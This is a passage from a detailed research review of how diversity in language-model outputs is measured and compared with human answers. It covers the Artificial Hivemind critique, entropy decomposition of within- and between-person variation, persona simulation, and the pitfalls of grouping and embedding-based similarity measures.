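Jiang and colleagues argued that the problem needed to be fixed in training rather than by users. Their evidence was that min-p sampling left most pairs of answers highly similar. The critics replied that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other remedies, and that min-p was a poor choice for the test. Human ratings collected by min-p's developers show no clear gain in diversity over ordinary sampling.

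In a simpler test, the critics then asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using the plain request and five alternatives. One alternative asked for a "creative" metaphor. Another told the model to think of the metaphor that most language models would produce and choose a different approach. The most effective alternative cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery.

All five rewordings raised the average diversity of each model's answers and of the whole pool. With the poet prompt, the average dissimilarity between answers in the pool (1 minus their cosine similarity) rose from 0.341 to 0.443. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because the poet prompt produced shorter ones.

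The evidence for more *ideas* is weaker. Among answers that Claude Fable 5 could assign to a recurring idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to 34% under the poet prompt. But the share of answers it could not assign roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45% under the two rewordings tested this way. Some of those answers may contain new ideas, and others may just be hard to classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, but the change was too inconsistent across topics to rule out chance. This fits NoveltyBench's finding that an instruction to be unique made only a small difference.

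The reworded prompts also did not clearly make the models differ more from each other. On the measure of average dissimilarity, the models' typical answers became slightly more alike under four of the five prompts, while variety rose modestly on two other measures. Models that all write as startling poets may still produce similar metaphors. The critics did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

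The experiment shows that a simple change to the prompt can shift the scores the original argument relied on. It gives no reason to think that training would fail. A version of Llama 3.1 trained for diverse output did very well on NoveltyBench, so prompting and training could work together.

### The revised paper

Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply, but they revised their paper on 6 October 2026, a few weeks after the critique. They now describe two visually prominent regions in the time figure instead of two clusters, acknowledge that pairs of answers to random prompts are not a matched baseline, and argue less strongly that training needs to change. These revisions match three of the critics' main objections. They kept the central claim of an Artificial Hivemind, and the revised paper still has no human answers to its prompts.

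### What a matched human sample would settle

The missing experiment is to give people the same prompts, ask for one answer each, and label and embed those answers in the same way as the models'. The critics tried this on three prompts but discarded the results because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

Even a modest sample of people would be informative for the time metaphor. If 50 out of 100 people chose a river, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the human share would still be far below the 85% found among single-metaphor model answers. If 85 people chose it, the famous example would be evidence that models imitate people well. One prompt would not settle the wider claim, though, because models converge much more strongly on some topics than on others.

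Human answers to many prompts would replace both disputed null comparisons. Researchers could directly test whether two models' answers are more alike than two people's. They could also measure how similar answers are when they express different ideas, first for humans and then for models, which would show how much of the 0.7 similarity comes from the models' shared style.

A sample with one answer from each person would not be a fair baseline for repetition within a single model, since a person asked the same question fifty times might also repeat themselves. Human answers also would not make cosine similarity a better measure of how similar ideas are. To test that measure, researchers would need people to judge which answers are alike, then check whether the scores match those judgments.

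The choice between prompting and training is also a separate question, because it depends on testing the remedies. The paper's urgency comes from the fear that people who keep reading similar answers will begin to think alike. Whether this happens is another separate question, and testing it would require following what people write after using the models.

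## Individuals and populations: which human variation a model is compared with

Human baselines usually contain one answer from each of many people, while model samples usually contain many answers from one model. The human answers may vary because people have different habits and tastes, but one model's answers to a fixed prompt vary because the software picks tokens at random.

Studies of output diversity use four kinds of sample:

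- *One person asked repeatedly* shows how much that person's answers change.
- *Many people asked once each* mixes the differences between people with each person's own changeability.
- *One model sampled repeatedly* shows how much the answers vary under a fixed prompt and settings.
- *Many models sampled once each* mixes the differences between models with the randomness in each one.

Changes in one person's answers are *within-person variation*, and differences from person to person are *between-person variation*.

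### Splitting the variation in two

*Entropy*, a measure from information theory, makes this split exact. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different answers, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The unit is the bit. A source that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that gives four answers equally often has 2 bits. When the answers come from several people, the total has two parts:

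H(answers) = H(answers | person) + I(answers; person)

H(answers) is the entropy of everyone's answers pooled together. The within-person part, H(answers | person), is the entropy of each person's own answers, averaged over people. The between-person part is the mutual information, I(answers; person), which measures how much easier an answer is to predict once we know who gave it.

Suppose four people each have a different favourite tree and always name it when asked for a tree. Their pooled answers are split equally among four trees, so the entropy is 2 bits. Each person's answer is fixed, so all 2 bits come from differences between people. A model that picks each of the same four trees with equal probability also produces 2 bits, but they all come from variation within a single source.

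| Source of the answers | Total | Within a source | Between sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people who always name their favourite | 2 bits | 0 | 2 |
| Four people who name their favourite 70% of the time and each other tree 10% | 2 bits | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| One model choosing evenly among the four trees | 2 bits | 2 | 0 |
| Four models, each choosing evenly among the four trees | 2 bits | 2 | 0 |

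All four rows have the same pooled shares, so a tally of answers can't distinguish them, but repeating the question reveals a difference. A person with a fixed favourite names the same tree again, while the model names a different one three times out of four. In the last row, asking a second model is no more likely to produce a different answer than asking the same model twice.

To separate the two parts, researchers need at least two answers from each person, which few studies have collected.

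### How often people repeat themselves

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States about one animal or politician each. A typical question was whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each participant judged 36 such pairs twice in the same session, and the two answers matched in 88% of cases.

That figure allows a rough estimate of how much variation lies within people and how much lies between them. If people lean equally strongly towards one option on every question, an 88% repeat rate means that they choose their preferred option about 94% of the time, which gives a within-person entropy of 0.34 bits. A question that divides the population evenly has a total entropy of 1 bit, so about two thirds of its variation would lie between people.

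Marti and colleagues also report an average agreement of 50% between different people, and conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. But the 50% can't be a simple rate of agreement. With two options and about 90 people per word, random pairs must agree at least 49% of the time, however the group splits, yet the values for individual words went as low as 33%. The 88% and the 50% are therefore probably on different scales, and comparing them may exaggerate how much people differ.

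The 88% is also likely to be higher than it would be for open-ended questions, because participants had only two options and could remember what they had chosen a few minutes earlier. NoveltyBench and the Artificial Hivemind studies never gave one person the same open-ended prompt twice, so they don't measure how often someone who names an oak today would name an oak again next month.

### Simulated people and real ones

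Some researchers want to use models in place of survey participants, which requires a simulated population whose members differ as people do. Murthy, Ullman and Hu tested whether models meet this requirement in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), using two tasks for which they had repeated human answers.

In the colour task, people saw a word such as "chalk" or "obligation" and clicked on the colour they most associated with it, out of 88. They did this twice for each word. The researchers could therefore measure the distance ΔE between one person's two choices as well as the distance between different people's choices, using a colour scale designed to match how different two colours look. For each word, they scored the population's *heterogeneity*, d, over its S members:

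d = (1/S) Σₛ |ΔE_internal(s) − ΔE_population(s)| / √2

If everyone shared the same associations, two choices by one person would on average be as far apart as two choices by different people. On a graph of one distance against the other, such a population would lie along the diagonal, and the difference between the two distances, divided by √2, gives the distance from that line. People's own two choices were generally closer together than those of two different people, and the human score, averaged over words, was 15.82 (95% confidence interval 15.18 to 16.58).

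The score reflects sampling noise as well as between-person variation, because two choices are a noisy sample of anyone's associations. Suppose there were four colours, each 40 units from the others. A population split into four equal groups would score 21.2 if each group always chose its own colour. If everyone instead picked among the four at random, the score would still be 10.6, even though everyone had the same associations. A population that always chose the same colour would score 0.

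Murthy and colleagues then built populations of 150 simulated people from each of ten open models with seven billion parameters. Each simulated person gave two colours per word, as numerical codes. To make these people differ, the researchers raised the temperature or placed a different text before each person's question. Some texts were personas, which gave a race, gender, age, home town and occupation. Others were unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, intact or with the words scrambled.

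None of the eight models that gave enough valid answers reached the human score. The unrelated and scrambled sentences increased heterogeneity more than the personas did, so the extra variation probably has little to do with how people differ.

The other task used the finch questions from Marti and colleagues. A clustering program estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of a word, based on which members gave similar sets of answers. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models' estimates were well below these values and were generally no higher for politicians than for animals. Yet the simulated people agreed with one another no more than real people did. Their answers varied a lot but did not form consistent groups, as we would expect if most of the variation were random noise within each simulated person.

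The paper compares *aligned* models, which had undergone preference training, with closely related versions that had not. The aligned versions usually had similar or lower heterogeneity, except for the Gemma models when temperature was varied. In a regression, alignment lowered the colour score by 0.495. If this coefficient is in the same units as the human score of 15.82, preference training explains very little of the gap between the models and people. All the models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so larger current ones may behave differently.

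### Many people against many models

Wenger and Kenett (2026) studied whether switching between chatbots brings more variety. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (*PNAS Nexus*), they treated each model as one respondent and compared the group of models with people. Their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), gives the detailed results.

They recruited 114 people through the survey platform Prolific and removed 12 who answered suspiciously fast or failed attention checks, leaving 102. They also tested 22 models, but the main statistics use only seven, each from a different developer, because related models might give similar answers. The seven include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B.

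All respondents completed three tasks. In the alternative uses task, they listed uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. In the divergent association task, they named ten unrelated nouns. In *forward flow*, they started from a word such as "snow" and wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. Wenger and Kenett joined each respondent's answers to a prompt into one text, embedded it and measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between respondents, with higher distances meaning more variety.

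| Task | Distance between models | Distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. On a separate measure of individual originality, the models did slightly better than people on the alternative uses and divergent association tasks and slightly worse on forward flow.

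The gap is large, but the paper overstates its statistical certainty. Seven models make only 21 pairs per prompt, and each model appears in six of them. The significance tests treat these overlapping pairs as independent, so p-values as small as 10⁻⁸⁰ mean little. The result also depends on these seven models, all of which developers have since replaced.

Wenger and Kenett controlled more carefully for answer format. Their original prompt for alternative uses included sample phrases such as "fly a kite", and the models wrote longer answers than people did. Removing the examples and telling the models that single words were fine brought the lengths closer together, but the average distance between models rose only from 0.427 to 0.459. They then kept only one-word uses from both groups, which gave distances of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, with an effect size of 1.1. They conclude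 that the difference lies in substance rather than structure. However, the gap was about half as wide as before (0.142 instead of 0.279), so format may account for more of the original gap than they suggest. The filter also changes which ideas remain, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

They also varied the *system prompt*, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's request. An instruction to be imaginative raised the distance from 0.459 to 0.503. A longer one that demanded bold answers and promised $200 for the highest score raised it to 0.576, which closed about two fifths of the gap with people. Even an instruction to be bland and unoriginal increased variety, to 0.492. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, reports that raising the temperature also made answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish.

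Models from one family were hardly more alike than unrelated ones. Five Llama models had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for models from different developers, on a larger set of objects. Wenger told Dolan that a chatbot's creative output will probably resemble what someone else gets from a different chatbot. The results support this for the models she tested, but they don't show that any one model repeats itself, because the study compared only answers from different models. The study also gave every model equal weight, although the variety the public receives depends on how many people use each one.

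Repeated runs of newer models come from Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and ran each version 100 times per model, then split the variation in the scores by its source:

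| Score | Model | Prompt | Repeated runs | Model and prompt combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality of the ideas | 41% | 36% | 11% | 12% |
| Number of ideas | 51% | 4% | 34% | 11% |

The last column covers prompts that affect some models more than others. The 41% describes differences in originality scores, so it need not contradict Wenger and Kenett. Two models can suggest the same uses for a bottle, but one can score higher by adding more unusual ones. Two runs can also receive identical scores for entirely different ideas. The shares also depend on which prompts the researchers chose, and ten very similar wordings would have made the prompt look less important.

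### Making one model stand for a crowd

A single model has no between-source variation, so it can imitate a population only if something stands in for individual people, most obviously a persona in the prompt. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that persona prompting is the wrong approach for chat assistants and that base models already contain many personas.

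Their argument starts from how people's next remarks in a conversation are distributed:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the remark, c is the conversation so far and z is the speaker, including their beliefs, mood and goals. The formula averages over everyone who might be speaking. A base model learns to continue text by many different authors, so each new run can amount to drawing a speaker and then drawing something that speaker would write. On this account, repeated runs of a base model resemble asking many people once each. Post-training is meant to produce a single, consistent assistant, so repeated runs of it would resemble asking one person repeatedly.

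By the same argument, short personas are a problem because thousands of people fit a description like "a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio", and two independent runs may produce two different nurses. Differences between people then look like inconsistency within one persona. This could have lowered the persona scores in the colour task, where each simulated person answered twice. Kang and colleagues recommend giving the model a long life story or a sample of the person's own conversation instead.

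One study compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. In one travel-planning exercise, the simulated user had a list of private preferences, and the other speaker opened with "How are you?" The real person and the base model replied that they were fine, while the post-trained model said it wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Post-trained models expressed three to seven times as many preferences per remark as people or base models did.

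On three of the collections, they also used MAUVE, which scores how closely the distributions of two bodies of text match, from 0 to 1. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and post-trained models scored substantially lower. This is good evidence that base models write more like users do, but weaker evidence about spread, because each conversation has only one real reply. MAUVE pools the replies to about a thousand conversations, so a model could score well even if it always gave the same reply to any given conversation. Within a single conversation, base models' eight replies varied more than those of post-trained models, but there were no other human replies to show how much they should have varied.

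Base models sometimes give off-topic replies. Kang and colleagues therefore propose a *tandem model*, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and a post-trained model chooses one without editing it. The tandem model kept nearly all of the base model's diversity.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, are less optimistic about base models. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other subjects, to teach it the format. The model strongly favored one image for four of the five topics they tested, though none of those images were in the training data. They then added a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, but this had no effect, and the model chose a river 48% of the time. It began to learn an implausible metaphor only when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. They also made base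 models converge much like post-trained ones by changing only the prompt. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences from the original training instead of creating them.

The two papers are compatible. A request for a metaphor in a fixed format leaves less room for differences between speakers than an open conversation does. People may also favour river metaphors, in which case a base model that does the same would represent them accurately. Neither study collected answers to the same prompt from many people, so the best evidence suggests that base models simulate crowds better than assistants do, but it doesn't show that they match a real crowd.

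*A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (2026) proposes that simulated participants should reproduce the differences between individuals as well as the group's typical answers. In its experiments, GPT-4's correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.687 and 0.699 across temperatures from 0.01 to 1.5, which suggests that a high correlation with the group is a poor measure of spread.

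### Should a model answer like a crowd?

The case for comparing a model with a population rather than an individual is that many people use the same model. If a million parents each invent a hero for a bedtime story, the heroes vary because the parents differ. If they all ask the same chatbot instead, the variety has to come from the chatbot's response distribution, so a chatbot as consistent as one person would give all their children the same hero.

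Zhang and colleagues also considered the opposing view, that an assistant is one respondent and should be as consistent as a person with a favourite car. A model that matched the distribution of human answers on matters of judgement would give each user an opinion drawn at random, and might contradict it the next day.

The right standard depends largely on what people would have done without the model. If they would have made up their own answers, the model should be compared with the crowd. If they would all have consulted the same baby-name book, the fair comparison is with the names they would have taken from it. People seem more likely to make up their own answers for stories, metaphors and brainstorming, so the crowd is usually the better standard for those tasks, while a single careful respondent is often the better standard for advice.

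A model could also satisfy both demands by giving each user consistent answers that differ from one user to the next. In the entropy formula, with "user" in place of "person", the within-user part would be small and the between-user part large. The usual tests can't detect this because every request starts a new conversation with no information about the user.

Each pairing of samples therefore supports a different claim:

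| Comparison | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Many people once, one model repeatedly | Whether people who all ask this model get less variety than they would produce themselves | Whether the model repeats itself more than one person does |
| Many people once, many models once, as in Wenger and Kenett | Whether different models vary as much as different people | Whether any one model is repetitive |
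| One person repeatedly, one model repeatedly | Whether the model is more repetitive than a person | Whether a population loses variety by using it |
| Many people twice, many simulated people twice, as in Murthy and colleagues | Whether simulated people have stable differences like real ones | How varied the model's ordinary answers are |

The multilingual study by Davey and colleagues covers the first two rows. They found high similarity among responses from one model, but without a figure for one person answering twice, this can't show that a model is more repetitive than a single person would usually be.

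## Grouping answers that say the same thing

Tree names are easy to group because two people who write "oak" have given the same answer. Longer answers need a grouping rule, and the choice of rule can reverse a comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' Fields Medal example for NoveltyBench, GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani four times out of five, but in a slightly different sentence each time. The eight people wrote only names, two of which were identical. Under a rule that merges only identical texts, GPT-4o would have five different answers out of five and the people would have seven out of eight. The model would look more varied than the people even though it named only two mathematicians.

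### From exact matches to broad categories

Researchers mostly use five kinds of grouping rule. They run roughly from those that merge the fewest answers to those that merge the most.

*Exact matching* groups answers that have identical text. Software first normalises each answer by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces, and sometimes articles and plural endings. This works well for single words, but it typically fails by separating answers that differ only by a typo, a synonym or a polite opening.

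To sort answers into *concept buckets*, a person or, more recently, a language model reads the answers, lists the ideas in them and gives each answer a label from the list. The critics of *Artificial Hivemind* labelled metaphors for time in this way. The boundaries between ideas are a matter of judgement, and some answers fit no idea on the list. If the list is based on the models' answers alone, more of the human answers will probably fit no label, and someone then has to decide whether to count those as one group or many.

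Here is how three rules would treat seven invented uses for a brick:

| Answer | Exact match | Concept | Broad category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstop. | doorstop | hold a door | weight |
| doorstop | doorstop | hold a door | weight |
| dorstop | dorstop | hold a door | weight |
| Prop a door open | prop a door open | hold a door | weight |
| Paperweight | paperweight | hold paper down | weight |
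| Build a wall | build a wall | build a wall | construction |
| Build a barbecue | build a barbecue | build a barbecue | construction |
| **Number of groups** | **6** | **4** | **2** |

In *pairwise judgement*, a classifier or language model compares two answers at a time, usually along with the prompt, and decides whether they are equivalent. Software then builds groups from these decisions, as in NoveltyBench. One version counts two answers as the same if each *entails* the other, meaning that the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other. This suits factual claims better than creative answers, since a name for a horse, such as "Greg", doesn't claim anything. It also splits answers that differ in detail. "A Prius, because it uses little fuel" entails "a Prius", but the shorter answer doesn't entail the longer one. Models tend to add reasons like this, so the rule could make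 their answers look more varied than they are.

*Embedding clusters* are groups of texts whose embeddings are close together, formed by a clustering program using a distance limit or number of groups that the researcher chooses. Many studies instead average the embedding similarity of all pairs of texts. With either method, texts on the same topic can score as similar even when they disagree. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two answers about linear graphs, which are points joined in a line. One correctly explains that the two end points have one connection each, while the other claims that every point has two, which would make a ring. The answers had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but people rated their overall similarity at 2 out of 5.

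People who know the field define *task-specific categories*, such as types of plot or exercise. A person or a model then labels each answer, and the result is the share of answers in each category. An equation to solve and a word problem about train fares might both count as "compute", so the result doesn't show the variety within that category. This grouping is acceptable if a teacher mainly cares about what kind of thinking an exercise requires, but it would be a poor way to count different exercises.

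### Errors in pairwise grouping

Sorting answers into groups requires equivalence to be *transitive*: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A classifier that looks at one pair at a time doesn't guarantee this. For example, it might match the horse name "Silver Mist" with "Luna Mist", and "Luna Mist" with "Luna Cascade", but not "Silver Mist" with "Luna Cascade". Each decision is reasonable, but together they don't define a set of groups.

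The count then depends on the order of the answers, at least under NoveltyBench's procedure of comparing each new answer with one random member of each group. If "Luna Mist" comes last, the other two names are already in separate groups, so the count is 2. If it comes earlier, it shares a group with one of the other names. The remaining name then has an even chance of being compared with "Luna Mist" and joining that group, so the count is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The average count over all possible orders is 1.67.

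Researchers can shuffle the answers many times and average the counts. They can also merge all answers connected by a chain of matches, which gives one group here, or require every answer in a group to match all the others, which gives two. Merging by chains is risky in large samples because a few borderline answers can connect ideas that have little in common. Or researchers can skip grouping and report the share of pairs that match, here two out of three.

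A second fault is that false merges accumulate. Suppose a classifier wrongly matches 10% of pairs that are really different. A new answer that has to be compared with seven existing groups has seven chances of a wrong match:

1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%

The more varied sample is undercounted most, because it has more groups. If the errors are independent, eight truly different answers will produce about 6.0 groups on average. A model that gives one answer seven times and then a different one will produce 1.9 groups instead of two. The measured counts therefore differ by a factor of just over three, rather than the true factor of four.

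Missed matches inflate the count. If the classifier misses 10% of real matches, eight rewordings of one idea have a 52% chance of producing at least one extra group, and the average count is about 1.5. Both kinds of error tend to narrow the gap between a varied sample and a repetitive one. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a classifier that confuses two ideas once will often confuse them again. An overall accuracy figure, such as the 79% for NoveltyBench's classifier, doesn't separate false matches from missed ones.

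### Why human and model answers group unequally

Errors can also create a gap that doesn't exist, if they are more common in one sample. Let s be the true share of matching pairs, f the false-merge rate and q the rate of missed matches. The observed share is

observed = s × (1 − q) + (1 − s) × f

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of pairs truly match in both the human and model samples. On model text, the classifier misses 5% of matches and wrongly merges 15% of different pairs. On human text, it misses 30% of matches and wrongly merges 5% of different pairs. It would then count 39% of model pairs and 24.5% of human pairs as matches, so people would appear clearly more varied.

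Grouping errors probably affect model and human answers unequally. Models usually write more than people, as they did in the multilingual study by Davey and colleagues. Long answers with the same main idea may differ in many details, and short answers may be unclear. Models also add headings, lists and stock openings, which can make unrelated answers look alike. People make typos and write fragments, so one person's "CX5" may not match another's "Mazda CX-5".

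A classifier trained only on model answers, as NoveltyBench's was, could make more errors on one-word human replies. We can't predict from the training data alone whether it would merge too many replies or too few.

Even within one task, style can be enough to separate human text from model text. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) tried to train small models to prefer teachers' comments on essays over comments written by models. The training error dropped sharply almost at once, which they attribute to differences in style that the training could exploit. A grouping classifier could pick up the same differences.

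One remedy is to remove superficial material before comparing texts, but this can widen or narrow the measured gap between models and people. Tan and colleagues masked names, numbers and quotations by replacing them with placeholders. Before masking, the embedding similarity among the models' comments on essays was 27% to 50% higher than among the teachers' comments. After masking, it was 48% to 59% higher. For mathematics problems, masking narrowed the gap from 41–112% to 17–60%. A study that masks its texts should report results with and without masking.

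### Form and content

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Tevet and Berant tested whether common measures of diversity respond to *content*, the ideas in a set of answers, or only to *form*, their wording. They give two sets of five replies to a person who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. One set includes "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really". The other includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Exact matching would count five different replies in each set, although the second set has essentially one idea.

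Two tests compared the diversity measures on three tasks: finishing a story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word prompt. In the decoding test, a language model wrote sets of answers at different temperatures or other sampling settings. In the content test, crowdworkers wrote sets with either varied or similar ideas, using different words in both cases. Each measure's score was its rank correlation with the known setting, which is highest when the measure ranks the sets in the right order.

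Many of the measures started as a way to score the similarity of two sentences. For a set S of n answers, Tevet and Berant turned similarity into diversity by averaging over all pairs and reversing the sign:

diversity(S) = −(2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σᵢ<ⱼ sim(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Measures that count shared or repeated word sequences tracked temperature well but did poorly on the content test. Measures built on neural language models did better on that test, and human raters did much better than any automatic measure. These results suggest that temperature mainly changes wording, so finding fewer repeated phrases at a higher temperature doesn't show that the model has produced more ideas.

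Human raters also have limits. In pilot runs, they gave badly written sets lower diversity scores unless told to ignore quality, and they struggled with more than ten answers at once. Tevet and Berant also found that people had trouble rating form and content separately, which makes it hard to build a standard that measures only one of them.

Embedding models have improved since 2020, but *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) still found low agreement between form-based and content-based measures on short sentences about everyday situations. The content-based measures were more reliable. However, a random collection of sentences can look diverse in both form and content, so researchers need to remove bad answers before measuring diversity.

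### Essays and dialogue

When studies measure diversity at more than one level, the gap between people and models can almost disappear at one of them. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) describe a software tool that measures different kinds of diversity depending on the embedding model the user chooses. They applied it to about 800 essays by people and about 800 by language models on the same topics, using one embedding model that represents meaning and another that represents writing style.

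| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, meaning | 89.0 | 83.8 |
| Vendi score, style | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Average distance, meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Average distance, style | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The Vendi score estimates how many completely dissimilar texts would be as varied as the sample. The scales for meaning and style differ, so scores can only be usefully compared within a row. The models' essays were nearly as varied as people's in meaning but less than half as varied in style.

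The near tie in meaning is weak evidence that models have as many ideas as people. The scores appear to pool all the topics, and essays on different topics will differ in meaning whoever wrote them. In a separate test, Su and colleagues scored 1,000 lines of news at 90.1 and 1,000 lines from four different kinds of source at 202.7. The topics add this sort of variety to both sets of essays, which could hide a difference between people and models on the same topic. This objection applies less to the style gap, but that gap may partly reflect differences between individual writers, since the human essays presumably come from many people with their own habits.

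In dialogue, models have exceeded the human reference. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, tested six open models on five tasks, with 10,000 inputs per task. They measured wording by the share of word sequences that were unique, grammar by how much the structures of sentences differed, and meaning by the distance between embeddings. The table shows two of the tasks:

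| Task | Aspect | People | Range of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next line of a dialogue | Wording | 40.25 | 40.68 to 50.53 |
| Next line of a dialogue | Grammar | 72.03 | 60.21 to 69.87 |
| Next line of a dialogue | Meaning | 44.38 | 45.25 to 46.69 |
| Short story | Wording | 59.04 | 52.28 to 56.90 |
| Short story | Grammar | 65.35 | 52.58 to 58.12 |
| Short story | Meaning | 44.90 | 41.90 to 43.91 |

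For dialogue, all six models scored higher than people on diversity of wording and meaning but lower on diversity of grammar. For stories, they scored lower on all three. Guo and colleagues attribute the dialogue result to the human text, which was scripted everyday conversations for English learners. The models often moved to more complicated subjects. The dialogue result is therefore weak evidence of creativity, since any source with fewer restrictions on its topics would probably have scored higher than these scripts.

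The study also has only one answer per prompt, so its scores measure variety across 10,000 prompts. They can't show whether the response distribution for any one prompt is narrow.

They do show that the three aspects are largely separate. Across models and tasks, the correlation between variety in wording and in meaning was −0.14. On stories, models trained to follow instructions had more varied wording than their base versions but less varied grammar and meaning. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar split between wording and meaning in Olmo 3. When Guo and colleagues raised the temperature, wording became more varied but meaning showed no consistent trend, as expected from Tevet and Berant's results.

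### Stories with the same plot

For stories, the most important similarity may be in the plot, which comparisons of wording or grammar don't capture. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), D K and Hatzel took one story as a reference and asked which of two others, written for the same prompt, had the more similar narrative, so they didn't have to define when two plots are the same.

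The human stories came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write stories based on them. D K and Hatzel used 44 prompts and chose stories of 200 to 300 words. They paired only stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the writers were unlikely to have influenced one another. Ten models then wrote two stories for each prompt.

For the largest comparison, GPT-5 summarised the themes, actions and outcomes of every story, which removed much of the difference in style, and an embedding model then compared the summaries. When the reference story was by a person and the choice was between another person's story and a model's, the other person's story was closer in only 30.8% of cases. When the reference story was by one of the seven larger models, a second story from the same model was closer than the alternative in mostly 80% to 90% of cases.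 The lowest rate for any model was 62.6%, for an early post-training version of a small Olmo model.

If people's plots were as alike as the models', the human figure would be much higher. Its exact value is less informative because it depends on which models supply the rival stories. When D K and Hatzel used GPT-5 to judge the stories directly and kept only its most confident judgements, the figure for the same human stories was 6.8% against leading commercial models and their closest rivals, 21.6% against mid-sized open models and 50.0% against small Olmo models. D K and Hatzel suggest that the strongest models write something close to an average human story, so their stories would be closer to any given person's story than another person's would be.

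In a further check against human judgements of 100 sets of three stories, the summary method agreed with the annotators 82% of the time. This is close to the best that could be expected, since the two annotators agreed with each other on 86% of the sets. The method's agreement was 80% when three different models had written the stories, but only 50%, no better than guessing, when a person had written the reference and two models the alternatives. The 50% estimate is rough, because there were only 11 sets of that kind and the annotators also found them difficult, but it is still direct evidence that a rule can work well on model text and poorly when human text is involved.

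### Exercises that ask for the same work

The teaching study by Tan and colleagues shows that a model can match people on one measure but differ greatly from them on another. The human material was 1,477 mathematics problems from a published school curriculum and 3,021 comments that 61 teachers wrote on students' essays. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote problems for the same units and comments on the same essays.

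Tan and colleagues compared the texts by measuring overlapping word sequences and embedding similarity, and by having Claude Sonnet 5 label what each problem or comment required the student to do. With an ordinary prompt, the models' texts were less varied than people's on all three measures. About 49% of the human problems required students to compute something, compared with 81% of the models'. Fewer than 1% of the models' problems required students to analyse somebody's reasoning, and fewer than 1% required them to connect two representations, such as an equation and its graph. Similarly, 48% of the teachers' comments included mechanical fixes, compared with 73% of the models'.

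They then asked the models for 20 different answers at once, which made the problems much more varied by the usual measures. Gemini's average embedding similarity fell from 0.536 to 0.342, just below the human figure of 0.347, where lower means more varied. By that measure alone, the problem was solved. But across the models, 64% of the problems still asked students to compute, and the rarest types were as rare as before. The new variety came largely from different numbers and vocabulary. (The 64% combines several models, so Gemini's own share may have been closer to the human one.)

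The human problems also had an advantage because curriculum authors plan a unit as a whole and have a reason to avoid repeating exercises, while the ordinary prompt asked a model for each problem separately. Asking for 20 problems at once is therefore the fairer comparison, and it still leaves a gap of 15 percentage points in computing tasks. Mislabelling is unlikely to explain this gap, since Claude's labels matched manual ones on 88% of a sample of 100 problems and on 92% to 96% of the comments.

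### Twenty-five measures of similarity

Qiu and colleagues went furthest in comparing different levels, using 25 measures that cover meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. To see which measures matched human judgement, they collected three ratings for each of 90 pairs of model answers from a pool of eight people. The raters judged overall similarity in the first round, and meaning and form separately in the second.

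Embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with the ratings of meaning, and had no significant correlation with the ratings of form (0.140). A measure that matches each sentence in one answer with the closest sentence in the other correlated more strongly with meaning (0.606). The best predictor of form was whether both answers used lists (0.590). The sample is small, and Tevet and Berant's experience suggests that raters may not have fully separated meaning from form. Even so, a correlation of 0.417 is weak support for using one embedding score to measure whether two answers share an idea.

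They then compared 18 models on 279 prompts from Infinity-Chat, the dataset behind *Artificial Hivemind*. For each measure, they calculated how different two answers were when they came from one model, from two models, or from a random pair of models and prompts:

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

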